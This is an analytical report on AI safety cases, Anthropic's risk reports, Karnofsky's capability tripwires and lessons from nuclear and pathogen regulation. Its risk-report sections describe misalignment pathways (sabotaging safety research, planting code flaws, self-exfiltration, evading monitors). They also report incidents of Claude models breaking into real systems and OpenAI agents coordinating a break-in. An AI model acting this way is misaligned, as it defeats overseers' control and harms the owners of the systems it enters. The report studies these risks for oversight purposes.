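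Feakins and colleagues also criticise how researchers choose hazards. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a model that pursues the wrong goal may do slight harm in one setting and great harm in another. They ask whether such a model becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. Developers with limited time have a reason to analyse severe harms first, but if they discard minor failures, they may miss warnings of severe ones with the same cause.

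Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the method itself. He thinks it has bad "epistemic effects", because a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that engineers already use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely serve to approve a decision. This is a good defence of the method, but it is weaker when a company with a product to release uses the method, because the company's incentive is the same however early the work begins. Some AI researchers suggest that reviewers should also consider an opposing "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are unconvinced, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered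 risk cases and rejected them.

Even a sound argument needs a standard of acceptable risk. In the UK, regulators expect companies to reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Frontier AI developers often ask how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as the previous model or a competitor's. The Oxford group warns that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if each new model carries 10 percent more risk than the one before, the tenth successor carries about 2.6 times the original risk.

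### One threat model in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is a practical example of such an argument. Anthropic produces these reports under its safety policy, and this 186-page report covers its models as they stood on 15 July. The most formal part concerns *misalignment*, which Anthropic defines as processing inside a model that could affect what the model does and that a fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal or contrary to the model's intended character. It mainly assesses Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

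The claim is that catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. Anthropic had called it very low in February. It considers eight pathways by which a model could cause such harm:

- holding back effort on safety research, or sabotaging particular projects
- planting hidden flaws in code, or corrupted training data, to help future misaligned models
- copying itself out of the company, or running secretly inside it
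- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

Anthropic adds the risk from these pathways to the risk from any other pathway and the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. For the eight pathways, it splits misalignment into kinds and multiplies three terms for each:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

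Misalignment is *pervasive* if it appears across a wide range of inputs and *context-dependent* if it needs particular conditions. Anthropic rates the terms in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
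| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

Much of the evidence depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the checks Anthropic relies on. In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic infers that if they were seriously misaligned, it would probably have seen signs by now. It also cites its experience with earlier models and experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found the misalignment easy to notice.

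Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, many other claims would fail too. The errors would multiply. Suppose the estimated chance of pervasive misalignment were 1 in 1,000 and safeguards were expected to miss 30 percent of the harm. If hidden abilities made the true figures 1 in 100 and 90 percent, the risk would be 30 times higher than estimated. Partly because of such uncertainty, Anthropic rated the risk "low" even though its analysis of the eight pathways suggested "very low".

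The argument for safeguards also depends on four claims. A misaligned model would have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it could then act. More attempts can make detection more likely. If Anthropic had a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of 30 attempts 96 percent of the time. With only three attempts, the chance falls to 27 percent. If the monitor can't recognise that kind of behaviour, the chance could be close to zero however many attempts there are.

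The weakest step is the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient. It amounts to saying that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and has an answer for each pathway it thought of. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight listed pathways doesn't rule out the rest. He argues that the list would be better evidence if Anthropic had built its defences without those eight pathways in mind and then tested the defences against them. He also thinks the analysis focuses too much on deliberate harm, because most of what went wrong at OpenAI in July looked to him like a side effect of agents pursuing other goals.

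Anthropic's partial reply is that its formula includes a term for unlisted pathways and that some of its evidence applies to them. A model that can't hide its intentions is easier to catch whichever route it takes. But this assumes that someone is monitoring the model. The Claude models that broke into real systems during tests left a record of their reasoning, yet Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest incident then known went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office complained that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Those tests took place in an outside partner's environment, whereas the argument about repeated attempts concerns use inside Anthropic. Even so, the incidents show that when nobody is monitoring a model, it can go unnoticed even if it can't act covertly.

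### How much outside reviewers could check

Three METR researchers assessed the misalignment analysis in October and describe their review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but they can't check whether that evidence is right or whether Anthropic left something out.

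METR had much more information when it reviewed the analysis of automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was more critical of the February analysis, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company hadn't adequately supported this claim.

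These reviews answer part of Greenblatt's objection, because someone with no duty to defend the release examined the case for it. But they came late. The November review covered models as they had been almost four months earlier, and Anthropic had released several more by then. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. METR also tried a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month so that its account of each company didn't start from that company's own argument.

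### Watching after release

Safeguards can fail in ways that no test of the model would detect. Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Citing the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

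The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no record to review. When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Anthropic also downgraded its February judgement about this risk.

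A list helped here to some extent, since it included biological weapons and Anthropic had built the required filter. But a KCI that measured how many of the dangerous requests reaching the filter were blocked would have shown no problem for all eleven months. The developer also has to measure what share of traffic passes through the filter. For example, if a filter blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests it checks but only 80 percent of them pass through it, it stops only 76 percent of all dangerous requests.

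### Feeding incidents back into the search

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows that the incidents an assessment finds depend on which transcripts people search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a July scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real system in January.

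The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four incidents again is useful but weak evidence that the scan works. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Anthropic could better estimate how much the scan catches by planting realistic examples of other kinds of misbehaviour among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

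The last step is to update the estimate as well as the list of incidents. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, more than twice as long as the earliest of the first three cases. Anthropic can use that delay to revise its estimate of the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It can do this before the next full report, because it also updates its assessment of misalignment risk when it releases a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes such an update in the November system card.

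## What is the case for fixed lists, and what do other hazardous fields show?

Defenders of fixed lists can argue that lists are faster to check, without claiming that any list is complete. Comparing a test score with a threshold that a company published years earlier takes minutes, whereas Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, and METR took until November to publish its review of the part on automated research. Defenders can also point to nuclear power and dangerous pathogens, where regulators have relied on lists for decades and have had time to discover what the lists missed.

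### Committing before the cost is known

A company is more likely to promise to delay a dangerous model if it is asked early, before it knows whether it will ever have to. Suppose a delay would cost $500 million and the company sees a 10 percent chance of reaching the threshold that would trigger it. The promise then has an expected cost of $50 million, which the company might accept in exchange for the trust of customers and governments. Once a model reaches the threshold, the cost is the full $500 million, and the same company might refuse to sign.

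The $500 million is also a reason to break or rewrite the promise. Publishing the promise makes doing so more embarrassing and gives safety staff a written rule to cite when their colleagues have a launch date to meet. OpenAI delayed Astra under a threshold it had published in 2023, although the company was under heavy public scrutiny at the time.

Without a written threshold, people can get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since met or nearly met the conditions, and the post argues that companies should now pause as if they had made these commitments. The exercise is weak evidence about what a real list would have done, because the conditions were written in hindsight. A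 real list from 2020 might also have halted development over a harmless result in a contrived test. But the post is right that nobody can hold a company to a standard it never wrote down.

Outsiders can check compliance with a fixed list by asking whether the company ran the test, what the model scored and what the company did next. To check a judgement about total risk, they need the evidence behind it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about its research. If several companies ran the same test in the same way, outsiders could also compare the companies, though this is mostly a potential benefit for now because companies word their thresholds differently.

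A company can also write a list quickly. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that thorough research on every threshold, test and safeguard could take years, while models kept improving. Companies build larger models without first doing a full analysis of costs and benefits, so he sees no reason for them to wait before committing to safeguards. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests that releasing risk management practices early and repeatedly improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

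Lastly, fixed thresholds limit motivated reasoning. People who want to release a model can find a harmless explanation for almost any ambiguous result, so it helps if an AI company decides in advance what counts as a warning. Many medical journals similarly require researchers to register the main outcome of a trial before it starts, so that they can't pick whichever outcome looks best afterwards. Thresholds still leave some room for motivated reasoning, because they don't determine how hard testers try to draw out the model's abilities.

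### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Company policies had given little explanation of where their thresholds came from. Karnofsky set out to show how someone might choose them. He asks whether an ability has a plausible path to harm, whether the damage could be very large, and whether the ability could appear fairly soon. The description of the ability also has to be precise enough to guide a test. The safeguards have to be difficult to put in place, because if a company can easily remove a risk, it should do so as soon as the risk looks plausible and doesn't need an if-then commitment.

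For damage, he looked for a real possibility of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. This excludes some serious crimes, such as large-scale fraud committed with AI, where banks might improve their defences after the first cases and before losses grew that high. In principle, he wants safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. If a safeguard cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, it would be worth up to $10 billion a year.

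He pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test that anyone could run in practice within about a year:

| Tripwire: a model that can... | Limit eval | Possible damage, according to Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt comparable but safe laboratory tasks, with and without the model | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 |
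| Raise several moderately funded state weapons programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts | Possibly well above a natural pandemic |
| Raise a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber specialists use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it | Hard to estimate |
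| Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and testers measure how many more flaws they find | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote | Hard to quantify |
| Do the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers track the pace of progress | Many dangers at once, some of them speculative |

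Testers can design easier tests around abilities that the limit eval requires, so a model's failure on one of them is evidence that it would fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, no harder practical test is left, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model is dangerous.

He based the six tripwires on conversations with companies, government institutes and specialists, followed by rough estimates of damage. None of the threat models behind them had yet been set out in an in-depth public report. He thought the argument for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than the argument for some of the others. Less than two years later, hacking ability led to the clearest case of a threshold slowing a developer down.

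The sketch also shows how a good list can narrowly miss the next problem. He mentioned planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible additions, because models with these abilities might work together on large operations, but he left them off his list of six. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in. Adding the item in 2024 would have given OpenAI a reason to look for that behaviour, but someone would first have had to define how much coordination was too much.

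### Do fixed rules beat expert judgement?

Psychologists have compared fixed rules with expert judgement since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl reviewed studies of how well clinicians and formulas predicted people's behaviour. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information about a person and reaches a conclusion, sometimes after talking to colleagues. The mechanical method combines the information using an equation or another fixed procedure, so the same facts always give the same answer.

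Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies and found mechanical prediction "almost invariably equal to or superior" to expert judgment. The mechanical method did clearly better in 64 studies, about equally well in 64, and clearly worse in eight. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, statistically combined the results of many studies and found that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better than the experts in 33 to 47 percent of studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent.

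The rules can be simple. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula giving every factor equal weight can often predict outcomes better than an expert. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since people weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

Meehl described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema this week, but he has just broken his leg. An unlisted danger in an AI system is likewise an important fact that the rule ignores. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to see too many exceptions, and a company could see them wherever they would let it release a product. A developer could let staff add safeguards that the rule doesn't require, but not waive any that it does.

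The evidence transfers poorly to catastrophes because researchers built and checked these formulas using known outcomes. A parole board can find out how many released prisoners committed another crime, but AI developers have no such record. If companies released 100 similar models and none caused a catastrophe, the risk from each model could still be 3 percent, because at that risk 100 releases would pass without a catastrophe about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even this rough upper limit wouldn't apply to a more capable model, since it wouldn't be similar to the earlier 100.

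Even with equal weights, someone has to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. In parole decisions, more past offences mean a higher risk, but in AI, even a fall in misbehaviour during tests can be a sign of higher or lower risk.

The studies also compare ways of combining information that researchers have already collected, so they can't show whether a list of warning signs is complete. They are more useful for narrower questions about AI that have plenty of known outcomes, such as which flagged transcripts turn out to be serious or which requests get past a filter. Developers could test simple formulas against their staff's judgment on those questions, and the record from psychology gives good reason to expect the formulas to do well.

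### Nuclear power's list of accidents

American nuclear regulation began with a list of possible accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy statement *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) explains the approach. Regulators assume that equipment will fail and people will make mistakes, and they choose a set of *design-basis accidents*, such as the loss of the water that cools the reactor. The plant must have safety systems that prevent or limit the harm from each one. For important systems, regulators also require designers to assume that any single component might fail, and they add margins to cover what they don't know.

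The fixed list gave applicants a clear target and inspectors specific things to check. It also required regulators to decide what to leave out. They excluded a rupture of the reactor vessel, for example, because they considered it too improbable.

Such decisions rested on a belief that the chance of a major accident was about one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that this number came from expert opinion and that early attempts to replace it with a calculation went badly. One contractor for an unpublished safety study in the 1960s concluded only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

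The manufacturers' estimates support the worry about motivated reasoning. In a dispute over whether a reactor might fail to shut down when needed, government staff put the shutdown system's failure rate at about one in 1,000, while General Electric put it at about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, called the company's estimate "nonsense". Regulators took about 15 years to settle the issue. Open-ended risk assessment can be slow and easy to bias when the manufacturer also supplies the estimates.

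### What the Reactor Safety Study found

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the total risk. Officials hoped he would reassure the public. Nearly 60 experts traced possible accidents with event trees and fault trees. The project cost several million dollars and became known by its report number, WASH-1400.

This method can reveal that a single mistake is the main threat to a plant's backups. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But suppose a maintenance crew leaves the valves on both pumps closed one time in 1,000. The chance of losing both is then about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the crew's mistake. A designer who checks only that the plant survives the loss of either pump will miss this risk.

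The draft of August 1974 put the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, almost 60 times what officials had assumed. For 100 reactors, that means one accident every 170 years on average, rather than the one every 10,000 years implied by the officials' figure. Wellock reports that most of the risk came from small coolant leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. The design-basis accidents and the burst vessel contributed much less. The study did support the AEC's hope that the consequences of an accident would usually be limited.

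The estimate of total risk was much less solid. A review group appointed by the NRC in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The study gave an error range of a factor of five, which the group considered too narrow. Data were scarce, the study's team couldn't properly quantify failures with a common cause, and some of its statistics were wrong. The team had also examined only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump control that made a certain kind of core melt ten times less likely, and many of the others lacked it.

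Lewis and colleagues also concluded that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, and that analysts should aim to show that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. In the years since the study, nobody had found a new accident route large enough to double the estimate, but some members still had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up.

Reviewers on the industry's side were less worried. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites a report from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, which conceded that the study had perhaps understated the uncertainty but not necessarily "greatly". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13, but it also judged the study most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. But core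 melts have since been more frequent than the final report predicted, and the upper end of Benjamin and colleagues' range is outside even the study's own factor of five, though there have been too few core melts for a precise comparison.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (NRC, 1979). It still supported using the method to compare designs or rank accidents where the data were good enough.

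### Three Mile Island and the move to both methods

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident combined a small leak with human error, and NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* notes that WASH-1400 had identified both as significant contributors to meltdown risk.

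Analysts had identified the danger, but regulators hadn't acted on it. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error. Pigford, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, wrote in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that engineers had already analysed and predicted an accident of this type. The presidential commission blamed part of the problem on lists, finding in its chapter on the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that a vast body of regulations tends to make companies concentrate narrowly on meeting them.

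The list had also led to the safeguards that limited the harm at Three Mile Island. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. The emergency cooling could have prevented the meltdown if operators had left it running. More than ten years earlier, General Electric had correctly argued that the official list left out small mishaps that could become serious, but it had also wanted weaker containment requirements in exchange for better emergency cooling. The AEC softened the wording of its containment rules but refused the exchange, and the containment was still there when operators turned down the cooling. The accident is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that protections against a listed danger can work against an unlisted one.

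After the accident, both major investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind WASH-1400. By 1995, the NRC had adopted a policy of using the method throughout its work to complement the traditional rules. Plants still have to cope with the listed accidents, while probabilistic analysis shows which dangers matter most, exposes combinations of failures that the list misses, and identifies requirements that add little safety. Regulators used it to write rules on failed shutdowns and on the loss of all electrical power. They also had owners examine their plants for weaknesses in a severe accident.

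American regulators have kept both methods in their newest rule, Part 53, which NRC (2026) dates to 30 March. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes it as a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing routes. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), an applicant must show that the radiation dose at the site's boundary would stay within 25 rem in a design-basis accident, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. For other accidents, the applicant must meet broader measures of risk.

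### Pathogens: names or abilities?

Laboratory regulators can either name dangerous organisms or describe what makes an organism dangerous. The American select agent rules list about 60 viruses, bacteria, other organisms and toxins by name. A laboratory that holds one generally has to register, have its staff vetted and accept inspections. A scientist can usually tell from the label on a vial whether the rules apply.

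Despite this clarity, a fixed list can omit a new disease for years. The SARS coronavirus killed almost 800 people in an outbreak that began in 2002, but regulators didn't add it to the list until 2012. A listed name can also cover too much. Some weakened strains of anthrax used in vaccines share a species name with the lethal ones, so regulators have to exempt them individually.

In 2011, news that scientists had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets prompted the American government to look at experiments as well as organisms. Its 2012 policy required extra review of research on any of 15 listed agents that was likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or helping it overcome a vaccine. An experiment that produced one of those effects in an unlisted pathogen fell outside the policy. The Department of Health and Human Services dropped the list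 of agents in a 2017 framework for funding decisions, which covers research that staff reasonably anticipate will create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

That definition can include an organism nobody has seen before, but applying it requires someone to predict what an experiment will produce. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained that the department gave no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Two laboratories planning the same experiment could disagree about whether it needed review. A definition based on DNA sequences would be more exact, but a National Academies committee concluded in 2010 that scientists couldn't reliably predict how dangerous an organism would be from its sequence alone.

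Regulators have sometimes combined the two approaches. In 2021 they expanded their list to include viruses made by inserting genes for the original SARS virus's harmful traits into the virus that causes COVID-19. The entry names both viruses, so laboratories can apply it fairly easily, but whether it covers a particular virus also depends on what the inserted genes do.

AI policies involve the same choice. xAI's numerical pass marks are like a list of named agents. Anyone with the test results can apply them, but they cover only what the tests measure. Anthropic's threshold for a model that can "significantly help" someone make a weapon is more like the 2017 framework. It covers methods that nobody has listed, but people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. A developer could reduce both problems by keeping the broad definition and publishing specific results that always count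 as meeting it, without treating the absence of those results as proof of safety.

### Where the comparisons break down

Nuclear analysts had data AI developers lack. By 1978 they could draw on several hundred reactor-years of operation, as well as failure rates for pumps and valves in other industries, yet they still claimed too much precision. They also had time, because a reactor runs for decades with roughly the same design. Rasmussen's study took three years. At the rate METR recently estimated, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double ten times in that period, and the models covered in the final report would be obsolete.

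Reactor engineers also had physics to fill gaps in the record. They can calculate how much heat nuclear fuel gives off after a shutdown without a destructive test. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting which abilities a training run will produce. Microbiologists can't always predict what a new organism will do either, but they can identify a stored sample and compare it with known relatives. Even after training, an AI model can do more once a user gives it a new tool or a long document.

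Pumps and viruses don't behave differently because they are being tested, though a pump that passes a mild test may still fail in the extreme heat of an accident. The people who run a plant are a closer comparison to frontier AI, since they may follow procedures more carefully while someone is watching. Human behaviour also gave nuclear analysts the most trouble. As late as 1995, the NRC acknowledged that its methods for assessing people's wrong actions and the influence of management were not fully developed.

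These differences weaken both approaches when applied to AI, but they probably weaken estimates of total risk more, because those estimates need a number for every important step. A developer can act on a dangerous test result without those numbers.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had a published warning about small leaks and human error, but nothing obliged it to change its priorities in response. The failure had little to do with missing data or physics. An AI developer that keeps a list can avoid the same mistake by setting a deadline for deciding whether to add each serious new finding and naming the person who must decide.

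## How have AI developers' safety policies changed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frontier safety policies between September 2023 and May 2024, and all three have rewritten them since. Each company still names dangerous capabilities in advance. The versions differ in how much else they fix:

| Policy | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Capabilities, tests, and detailed safeguards for the next level | Safeguards for later levels |
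| Anthropic, October 2024 | Capabilities, and the standard that safeguards must meet | Tests, and the means of meeting the standard |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four capability thresholds and a minimum set of safeguards | Tests, most later safeguards, and any further threat models |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Four categories of danger, with limits tied to scores | Tests, and categories to add later |
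| OpenAI, April 2025 | Three categories with thresholds, and criteria for adding more | Tests, and which safeguards are good enough |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Capability levels, with a recommended level of security for each | Tests, and most safeguards against misuse |

### Anthropic's first two years

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. It described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic couldn't yet tell what protection models several generations away would need. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

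In October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Predefined tests "may miss emerging risks", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and they can also be triggered by models well below the level that matters. The change was also practical, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them in advance no longer made sense.

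The change moved the burden of proof onto the developer. Suppose a policy lists a biology quiz and a model scores below the pass mark. Under the old rule, the developer has done what it promised. Under the new one, someone at the developer has to explain why a low score is good evidence that the model can't help with a weapon, and colleagues can dispute that explanation. The same update made a similar change to safeguards, replacing detailed ASL-3 controls with a description of what the controls had to achieve.

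The earlier fixed rules made breaches easy to spot. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with better ones without updating the policy. Neither breach mattered much, but both were noticed because the policy set a date and named the tasks. A weak affirmative case for safety would be harder to spot because it wouldn't break a specific requirement like these.

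Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

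Anthropic's reasoning for the May change is plausible. The biological danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and a widely shared jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to make that possible. However, Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month, so it relaxed part of the standard just as it was about to take effect. Supporters of fixed lists fear this kind of change, even if the relaxed version was better.

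### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such sentence.

Anthropic explained the rewrite by assessing what its first policy had achieved. It thought the policy had led its staff to build better safeguards, especially filters against weapons requests, and that other companies had adopted similar rules. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act. That mostly didn't happen, partly because the company could rarely say for certain that a model had crossed one.

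Biology is Anthropic's main example. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

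Anthropic thought that one company alone might be unable to meet the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, because RAND, a research institute, judged its own top standard for protecting model weights to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these levels to make compliance easy, but it says it rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose.

It chose to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. The current version has four thresholds:

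| If a model can... | Anthropic plans to... | Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should argue convincingly that... |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and share the worst threat pathways with policymakers | Well-resourced groups won't either, which probably requires security against theft by states |
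| Sabotage important work in settings where people rely on it heavily | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk | Models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, and log and analyse all critical AI development | State-backed users, company insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

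The approach in the right-hand column requires an argument and doesn't prescribe tests. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, or which safeguards will be enough. It also admits that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". To address this, it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

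GovAI points out that Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of harms, along with cyber operations, which had never had a threshold. Anthropic gave no reason, but GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to be catastrophic.

Five months later, hacking by AI agents was the most prominent safety problem in the industry. Anthropic's models still had cyber safeguards after the company took hacking off the list, because it manages many risks outside this policy. In September it widened the margin on its cyber filters. But it still hadn't published a level of hacking ability at which it would do more.

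### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It always covers internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

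Anthropic has to state how much risk remains from each threat model after its safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also say how it chose its threat models. The four in the table are a minimum, so Anthropic can add others but doesn't have to.

A developer might argue that its model adds little risk because competitors sell equally dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this added risk *marginal risk* and allows the argument under certain conditions. It must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its report, even where its own contribution is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and the marginal risk argument helps justify going ahead, Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to seek regulation.

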